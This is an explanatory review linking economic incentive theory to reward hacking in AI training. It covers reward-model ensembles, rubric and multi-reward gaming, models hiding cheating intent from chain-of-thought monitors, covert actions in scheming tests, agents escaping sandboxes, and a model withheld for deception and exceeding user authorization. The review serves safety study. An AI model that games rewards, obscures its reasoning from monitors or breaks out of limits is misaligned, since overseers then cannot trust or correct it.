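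In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and combining them with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially reduced performance. With a smaller penalty, the better measure allowed a much stronger incentive, as Baker's model implies.

This design favored ensembles because the wrong labels were random, so the reward models could partly cancel out one another's mistakes. Human raters also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models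 were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but they disagreed about answers that a policy had chosen to get a high score from one of them. Reward models built from the same pretrained model tended to overrate the same answers.

Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining worked better than ensembles with the same pretraining, and both worked better than a single reward model, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. All five members of the ensemble shared these errors, so a cautious rule that penalizes disagreement could not catch them. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members leaves 60% of a single member's error variance, and adding more members cannot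 bring it below 50%.

Later work mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three separate output layers and found that this reduced the fall in the gold score. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other approaches, such as averaging the parameters of several reward models. It also cites a comparison in which ensembles with small separate adapters were harder to hack than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. That fits Eisenstein and colleagues' result, since members that share more parameters probably share more errors.

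### Rubrics and the models that grade them

A rubric for a medical question might have separate criteria for naming the likely cause, advising a visit to a doctor and listing warning signs. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Developers use rubrics for tasks that have no automatic checker.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors by the grader from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three judges, all more capable models, then marked the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria for which all three judges rejected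 the credit.

| Grader in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors, but both graders failed in similar ways. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answers never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the required point.

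Using the strong grader did not fix the gaps in the rubric. The three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on avoiding faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer needs than all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

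This comparison supports the explanation that the rubrics missed important faults, but it shows only a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each condition. In addition, AI judges gave the final verdict, and they may make some of the same mistakes as the graders.

Adding criteria does little to correct a grader's general biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score as true quality plus noise and a bias toward features such as length, flattery and self-praise. If the grader is more lenient whenever an answer includes a claim to be thorough, that one claim can raise the score on many criteria at once. Thirty criteria scored by the same grader may then give little more protection against reward hacking than one.

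### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, which resembles Bentham's secrecy about exam topics. They score all answers to a given prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

In ordinary rubric training on science questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 67.5% near step 200. It then fell 21.5 points to about 46% at step 600, even though the training grader's score kept rising. With half the criteria dropped, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak and finished at about 53%. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would therefore have given a much better model than training for 600 steps with half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average late score from 28.2% to 30.1%.

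The theory of secret pay schemes gives little reason to expect more than this. In Ederer and colleagues' model, the agent balances her tasks because she dislikes risk. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, randomly dropping criteria changes only the scale of the average push toward each answer. It also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage comes from a single criterion. They offer this as an intuition for why dropout helps, not as an established mechanism.

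Another option is to repair the rubric. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), rubrics written before training lack safeguards against hacking, and revisions made during training address only tricks the model has already used. RubricArmor simulates the hacking in advance and changes the rubric to catch the faults this exposes. This could close gaps that random dropping leaves open, provided the simulation includes the tricks the model would find.

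### Trading one valid reward for another

Three papers from autumn 2026 show that a sum of rewards can fail even when each reward measures something the developer wants. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Under a plain sum, a wrong answer with the right format and length scores 2, while a correct answer that fails on both scores 1. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. Once nearly all the answers were short and wrong, training had few correct ones to reinforce.

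Their remedy changes the weights during training. It raises the weight on any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. Here are the results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, with accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
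| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Adaptive weights prevented the loss of accuracy but reduced the gains in format and length. Equal fixed weights produced a higher simple average of the three scores, so adaptive weights are an improvement only because accuracy matters more than format and length. The benefit was small when the rewards already rose together. With rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the overall score increased only from 78.9 to 79.5.

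A reward can also lag because it is a bad measure. This method would then push the AI model harder toward that reward and increase gaming, as in Chaigneau and Sahuguet's economic model.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) compared more ways of combining rewards. In one experiment, a model earned one reward for solving a mathematics problem and another for using fewer than 200 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model generates. Many correct answers could have fit within that limit. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, after training, solved a problem at least once in four attempts.

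| Rule for combining the rewards | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Constrained | 22.2% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Under most of the rules, the model learned to write a bare guess. Even a 10% weight on brevity could outweigh correctness, because the untrained model solved only 7.6% of problems with four attempts at each. Its average reward for correctness was therefore at most about 0.07 per attempt, while any short guess earned 0.1. GRPO's rescaling makes this worse, because when none of the answers to a problem is correct, brevity has the same influence as if it had earned 1 instead of 0.1.

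The minimum fails for another reason. A long correct solution earns nothing, just like a wrong one, but a short guess is occasionally right and then earns the full reward. The constrained rule adapts a method that Ted Moskovitz and colleagues published in 2024. Thresholds can stop a model from pushing a reward to an extreme, but here the brevity reward was either 0 or 1, so it had no extreme to reach, and the model earned it without solving the problem.

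The successful rule, trust-anchored gating, gives 0 for any wrong answer, 0.5 for a long correct one and 1 for a short correct one. To choose which reward comes first, the method briefly trains a separate copy of the model on each reward and picks the reward that changes the model least. It picked correctness in every experiment, but Li and colleagues point out that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the true goal. The method also requires one goal to come before all the others.

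Li and colleagues also tried a plainly flawed reward, given for any negative final answer. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, lowering the reward's weight from 50% to 10% only delayed the shift to nearly all negative answers. With Qwen3-4B, a 10% weight was safe. A developer who tested the weights on one model could therefore be badly wrong about another.

### Buying back points in medical advice

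*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same kind of trade-off within a single rubric. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions. An AI judge then scored its coverage, meaning how much of the usual kind of rubric its answers covered, and its appropriateness, meaning how well they met separate criteria written by physicians.

When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral to a doctor. The researchers could see the incentive to write this way before training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

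One proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If ten criteria have equal weights, meeting any one of them adds 0.1 to a summed score. A ProRubric group with a combined weight of 0.3 might contain three of them, two easy ones that the model meets 90% of the time and a hard one that it meets 20% of the time. If successes are independent, meeting the hard criterion raises the expected score by 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, while meeting an easy one raises it by only 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.054. ProRubric also rewrites each group as one requirement and specifies a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care.

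| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing how the scores combined helped much more than changing the weights or shortening the answers, but ProRubric recovered less than 40% of the loss, and putting all the criteria in one group did no better. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's, because adding correct but unrequested material still raised the score. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was heavy enough to stop the model from learning.

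Training the model to imitate good answers from the same dataset, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3 but lowered scores on medical and science exams. Summed rubric rewards lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it in writing.

### Missing coverage, shared errors or bad weights?

The cause of the damage depends on where the reward comes from. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the checker measured correctness well, so the damage came almost entirely from how the rewards were combined. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct recovered 87% of what had been lost by adding the two rewards with equal weight. In medicine, combining the rewards better recovered far less, which suggests that much of the remaining loss came from faults the rubric didn't penalize.

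Grader errors also mattered. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to 1.0 in medicine and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. Shared errors best explain the hacking that remained in ensembles trained on human preferences.

Random dropping and smaller weights mostly reduced or delayed hacking. Rubrics often changed its form, as models learned to pad their answers with whatever the criteria mentioned. Gating nearly eliminated hacking in mathematics, but only because the developer had one reward good enough to put first. Medical advice has no comparable checker, and a better rule for combining scores can't provide one.

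## Which reasons for weak incentives carry over to AI training?

Two of the economists' reasons for weak incentives don't carry over to AI training, because a developer doesn't have to pay a model for taking risks or working hard. But a model usually has several tasks at once, and only some are easy to score. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argued that this is enough for the lesson of multitask theory to apply.

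They start from the observation that contracts are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can foresee every situation and a court can't verify everything that matters. They think reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and call the resulting errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". For example, a developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but not for making room for other drivers. She may therefore have to reward speed less than she could, or leave an easily measured result out of the reward altogether. They argue by analogy and don't offer a model of training or an experiment, so each reason for weak incentives needs to be checked separately.

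Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that training gives a model an incentive for a behavior when it makes that behavior more probable. The table uses "incentive" in this sense, which doesn't require the model to want reward. The table also includes the safeguards that organizations combine with weak incentives.

| Reason or safeguard | Does it carry over? | Counterpart in AI training |
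| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk aversion | No | None |
| Compensation for effort | No | None |
| Effort substitution | Where a limit binds | Limits on answer length, computing, model capacity and training signal |
| Unpaid effort | Partly, but training can erode it | Behavior learned before reinforcement learning |
| Subjective evaluation | Weakly | Human raters and model judges |
| Secret rules | Mostly not | Checks that never affect training |
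| Separate jobs | Possibly, with little testing | Separately trained models |
| Limits on actions | Yes | Sandboxes without internet access |
| Choosing agents for their motives | Yes, if the tests are reliable | Training on principles, withholding models that fail tests |
| Leaving a measure unrewarded | Yes | Hiding a model's reasoning from graders |

### Risk and effort

A worker on commission wants extra pay for bearing the risk of a bad month. A noisy reward doesn't hurt a model in this way. Noise does slow learning, but the developer can offset that by scoring more answers, so noise alone is no reason to weaken the reward.

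When the model works harder, it also uses more of the developer's computing time, but she doesn't have to persuade it to do the work. Gaming therefore gives her a reason to weaken the reward only if it makes the output worse or takes the place of something better.

Holmstrom and Milgrom write that risk aversion "is not essential" to their analysis. The case for weak incentives in AI training has to rest instead on competition between tasks and on what the model does without reward.

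### Do tasks compete inside a model?

A teacher has limited hours, so time spent on one task leaves less for others. A model may have a maximum answer length, a computing budget for each answer and a limited number of parameters, and the developer can afford only so much training. If an answer can have 300 words and the model uses 250 for facts that earn credit, it has 50 left to explain them. A limit creates this conflict only if the model reaches it. Limits also don't explain all neglect, since the medical answers that got worse under rubric training did so partly by becoming longer.

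Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a much more general claim. They argue that any optimized AI system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, regardless of the training method. They have five axioms:

- An output has at least two qualities that matter. Call their number N.
- The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
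- The model responds to the evaluation.
- It divides a finite budget, such as computing, among the qualities.
- Tools interact, so a system with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities, where α is the share of pairs of tools whose interaction matters.

Let wi be the true importance of quality i and ri its weight in the reward. Wang and Huang assume that the model behaves as if the quality had a weight of λri + (1 − λ)wi if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wi if not. They call λ the "alignment gap". It is the degree to which the model follows the evaluation instead of the true goal. Dividing by wi gives their distortion index:

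Di = λri/wi + (1 − λ) for an evaluated quality, and Di = 1 − λ for any other.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and the reward model weights user satisfaction at twice its true importance and accuracy at half. The index is 1.5 for satisfaction, 0.75 for accuracy and 0.5 for anything the reward model ignores, so the developer should expect flattery. Wang and Huang point out that the developer can often calculate ri before releasing the model by differentiating the reward model. She would still need experts or user studies to estimate wi.

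The index is better for comparing qualities than for judging one alone. Wang and Huang say that a model underinvests in an evaluated quality whose index is below 1, but the budget is finite, so the investment also depends on the other qualities' indexes. Suppose two equally important qualities take the same effort to produce, and the evaluation covers only one, at half its true weight. That quality's index is 0.75, yet the model gives it more than half the budget, because the other quality's index is only 0.5.

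A more serious objection is that Wang and Huang assume the alignment gap instead of deriving it. Their axioms don't determine where a real model's λ falls between 0, where there is no distortion, and 1, where the model does nothing about unevaluated qualities. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing a model's behavior with and without evaluation. But λ presumably depends on how long and how strongly the developer trains the model, which is what she would want to learn from the theory.

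A score that covers fewer qualities than exist doesn't necessarily cause distortion. A single score equal to the output's total true value gives exactly the right incentives. In reply to a similar objection, Wang and Huang point out that one overall score discards most of the information about quality, but a good incentive only requires the score to rise when the model does something valuable. Such scores are rare in practice, so this objection applies more to the word "any" in the warning than to the warning itself.

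### Does hacking grow as models get more tools?

Wang and Huang also claim that hacking becomes more severe as a system gets more tools. If every pair of tools interacts (α = 1), 10 tools create 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. As tools are added, coverage falls toward zero unless evaluation spending grows with the square of the number of tools.

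Less coverage doesn't necessarily mean more distortion. Wang and Huang's proof assumes it does, but in their own model a system with no evaluation has no distortion, because every quality's weight is then (1 − λ)wi and the system divides its budget in the ideal proportions.

The table shows what happens between these extremes when λ is 0.5, all qualities are equally important, and each one equals the square root of the effort the model puts into it. In the middle column, each evaluated quality has its true weight in the reward. In the last column, the reward's total weight stays the same as coverage falls, so each evaluated quality gets more weight.

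| Share of qualities evaluated | Value achieved, same weight on each evaluated quality | Value achieved, same total weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 89% |
| 33% | 94% | 82% |
| 10% | 96% | 55% |
| 1% | Over 99% | 20% |

So the claim is right if the reward concentrates on the few qualities it still covers, and wrong if the reward becomes a smaller part of what drives the model. Training methods that rescale rewards, such as GRPO, may be closer to the last column. Wang and Huang sensibly propose testing this by giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that nobody evaluates, but they report no experiment.

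Wang and Huang also suggest that a capable enough model will start to weaken the evaluation itself, for example by producing work that is too complicated to check. This would begin once the model is capable enough that weakening the evaluation brings more reward than doing more work. Above that threshold, a more capable model could be worse for the developer. Wang and Huang present both ideas as conjectures. The conjectures depend on the additional assumption that evaluation covers less as models become more capable, and the argument for a threshold is incomplete.

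### What does a model do without reward?

A fixed wage works for the home contractor because he does some careful work without extra pay. The closest equivalent in AI is the reference policy, which has many useful habits from pretraining and imitation of good answers. Some developers also add character training, which teaches traits such as honesty. This baseline can be better than what reward produces. The medical model did about twice as well on the physicians' criteria before rubric training as after.

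The model's baseline behavior is more robust than the contractor's in one way. A one-cent bonus makes the contractor abandon careful work, but under a KL penalty, a small difference in reward changes the model's behavior only slightly. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a careful or a hasty answer, and the hasty one earns 0.01 more reward. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the hasty answer 52.5% of the time.

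In another way, the baseline is more fragile for a model than for a worker. Paying the contractor to hurry once doesn't remove his courtesy, but a model's good habits depend on the same parameters that the reward changes, so training on one quality can damage others. Anthropic's two experiments with reward hacking had different results on how far bad habits spread, and adding a reward for brevity made a model's accuracy in mathematics collapse. A developer may have to keep renewing the baseline during training, whereas an employer can usually take it for granted.

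Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why employers can do so. They describe a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human mover whose contract doesn't mention vases either walks around it. She knows that she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed, because law and custom add implied terms to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution for AI will also need to draw on norms from outside the reward.

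Their robot knew nothing about customs, but a language model has read a lot about what people expect from movers and can probably work out the implied term. But it may not follow the term even if it knows it. METR's tests showed that a model may keep hacking after a prompt asks it not to. A mover who breaks the vase faces consequences, but a model in training has a reason to avoid breaking it only if someone puts a penalty into the reward or earlier training has made the model care.

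### Judges that learn too

In firms, the main difficulty with subjective evaluation is that the boss can save money by denying that the work was good. This difficulty disappears in AI training because a developer saves nothing by withholding a reward. Flattery becomes a bigger problem, because an employee might get one rating a year, while a model in training gets thousands of scores, and the algorithm reinforces whatever pleased the judge. A finished reward model is also a fixed formula, even if it was trained on people's subjective opinions, so it keeps rewarding the same trick, whereas a supervisor can stop after seeing it too often.

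Agarwal and colleagues therefore train the judge as well. In their model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to check. Let Ω be the solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer that nobody checks, and let P be the difference between the solver's reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. The solver does better by working honestly if the probability of an audit is greater than Ω/P.

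The auditor earns g for catching a bad answer, loses f for a false alarm and pays k for every audit. Auditing pays only if the share of good answers is below (g − k)/(g + f). The two sides' incentives therefore balance when

- the audit rate is Ω/P, and
- the share of good answers is (g − k)/(g + f).

With Ω = 0.5, P = 1, g = 1, f = 0.5 and k = 0.1, the auditor checks half the answers and 60% are good. Doubling the penalty to P = 2 leaves the share of good answers at 60% but halves the audit rate to 25%, because the auditor can deter the solver with fewer checks. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching bad answers raises the share of good ones to 76%. In this model, the auditor's incentive affects honesty more than the solver's does.

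Training doesn't naturally settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues let a program adjust both sets of rewards during training. They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that solved programming problems or declined to answer. It reduced hallucinations (wrong solutions offered as right) by as much as 52% compared with the best alternative and, on a separate set of problems, by 32% compared with a fixed reward for correctness. This is encouraging evidence for judges that adapt, but programming is a favorable case because tests can often show whether the solver or the auditor was right, which would be harder to establish for medical advice.

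### Can a developer keep the scoring rule secret?

The coin toss in Ederer and colleagues' pay scheme works only if the agent is risk-averse, and a model isn't. This is consistent with the modest benefits of dropping rubric criteria at random.

A fixed scoring rule doesn't stay secret for long either. Even if the developer tells the model nothing about the rule, each score carries some information about it, and training uses all of that information.

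One version of secrecy does carry over to AI training. If the principal waits for the results and then applies whichever formula pays less, neglecting one task costs the agent money even if she doesn't mind risk. The AI counterpart is to set the reward to the lowest of several scores. This helped with ensembles of reward models but failed in the mathematics experiment.

A developer can also keep a check out of training and use it only to evaluate the model. The model can't learn a rule directly from scores that never affect its training. It may still recognize that it is being tested, and the protection weakens if the developer keeps changing the training until the model scores well on the check.

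### Separate models for separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly train one copy of a model with strong rewards on code and keep a lightly trained copy for advice. The two copies would not share parameters, so bad habits from the coding rewards couldn't spread to the adviser. But the adviser would also miss any useful skills the coder learned, and many requests need both code and advice in one answer.

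Dividing work among models can create new problems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervisor model that hands out subtasks and combines the results. The supervisor doesn't see everything its subordinates have read, can't interpret their parameters and may not see their reasoning, so it depends on reports that could be misleading if the subordinates' goals differ from its own. The paper argues for applying economic theory to such systems but doesn't test whether dividing the work reduces hacking. The solver and auditor come closer to a test because they have separate jobs and rewards, but part of the improvement may have come from adjusting the rewards during training.

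### Limits on what a model can do

Restrictions on actions carry over well, but they relate to incentives differently. Firms use restrictions in place of strong incentives. In AI training, the action a developer wants to block is often a way of earning the reward, such as reading the hidden tests. Strengthening the reward makes that action more attractive, so strong incentives require tighter restrictions.

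OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach is currently to train frontier models without live internet access. The company runs them in sandboxes that restrict what they can do, isolates the work from the underlying computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape.

The limits have failed before, most seriously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI now says it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. Limits also don't prevent gaming that uses only permitted actions, such as flattering the grader.

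### Can developers choose models with good motives?

The recent economic models of hiring imply that a firm should choose a manager who already cares about what it measures badly. An AI developer can also try to create that motive through training. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a test with Apollo Research, in which researchers trained two models to read and reason about written principles against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information.

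| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

This is a large effect, but some rare, serious failures remained. OpenAI also warns that the models may have behaved better because they were better at recognizing tests.

Developers can also decline to use a model whose motives look bad. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorized. Training new models until one passes the tests can weaken this safeguard. If a badly motivated model has a 10% chance of passing, a developer that independently trains 10 such models and releases one that passes has a 65% chance of releasing a badly motivated model. The tests then become a performance measure for the whole development process, even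 if no model is rewarded for passing them.

### Reasoning that developers leave unrewarded

The clearest use of weak-incentive logic in AI training concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Another model can check this text for signs of cheating. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

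With enough training, lowering the reward whenever such signs appear can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. The OpenAI researcher Bowen Baker (not the economist George Baker) and colleagues found this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), and they recommended against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

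OpenAI adopted a similar position in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

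Holmstrom and Milgrom's school ignores test scores when setting pay so that teachers won't neglect teaching reasoning. In the AI case, the developer leaves the chain of thought out of the reward for a different reason, to keep the chain of thought informative. Courty and Marschke's test for gaming rests on the same idea, that a measure can lose its connection with the truth once rewards depend on it.

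Because the rule hides the reasoning from graders, they may reward cheating that is visible only there. The rule also protects the reasoning only partly. Rewards for the final answer still change the parameters that produce the reasoning, so they could make it less informative even if no grader reads it. And a developer who discards training runs with suspicious-looking reasoning favors reasoning that looks innocent.

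Developers can break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen chains of thought during part of its recent models' training. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. So a limited amount of such grading may do little harm, which is compatible with Baker and colleagues' finding that strong pressure is harmful.

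### Does competition push developers toward stronger training?

Even if weaker training is better, a developer who chooses it may lose customers to one who doesn't. But if weak incentives make a product better and buyers notice, competition favors the developer who uses them, just as it favors a firm that chooses the right pay scheme. For example, patients may avoid a medical assistant that buries its advice to see a doctor.

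Competition pushes developers toward stronger training when buyers compare models by the same benchmarks that developers train for, or when the harm falls on somebody else. For example, Hugging Face was not paying for the agents that broke into it. Stronger training also tends to raise test scores at once, while the loss may take months to appear.

Developers say they feel this pressure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. OpenAI has an interest in describing its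 restraint as harmful to its position and in having rules bind its rivals, so these statements are weak evidence of how large the disadvantage was. They are also more about whether to train at all than about how strongly to pursue a given reward. Some developers' decision to drop the KL penalty, partly because it slowed training, is more direct evidence on incentive strength, although they didn't attribute it to competition.

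Restraint by one company can also make restraint easier for another. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* argued that OpenAI's decision to withhold its model left Anthropic with a lead, which made it easier for Anthropic to hold back its own next release. This works only while the cautious companies are ahead, and it gives a company that is behind a chance to catch up.

A common standard would need someone to check compliance, because outsiders can't normally see a developer's rewards, penalties or length of training. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes an early attempt at outside checking. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive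 to subvert their developers' intentions, and it will publish a report on training incentives. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable.
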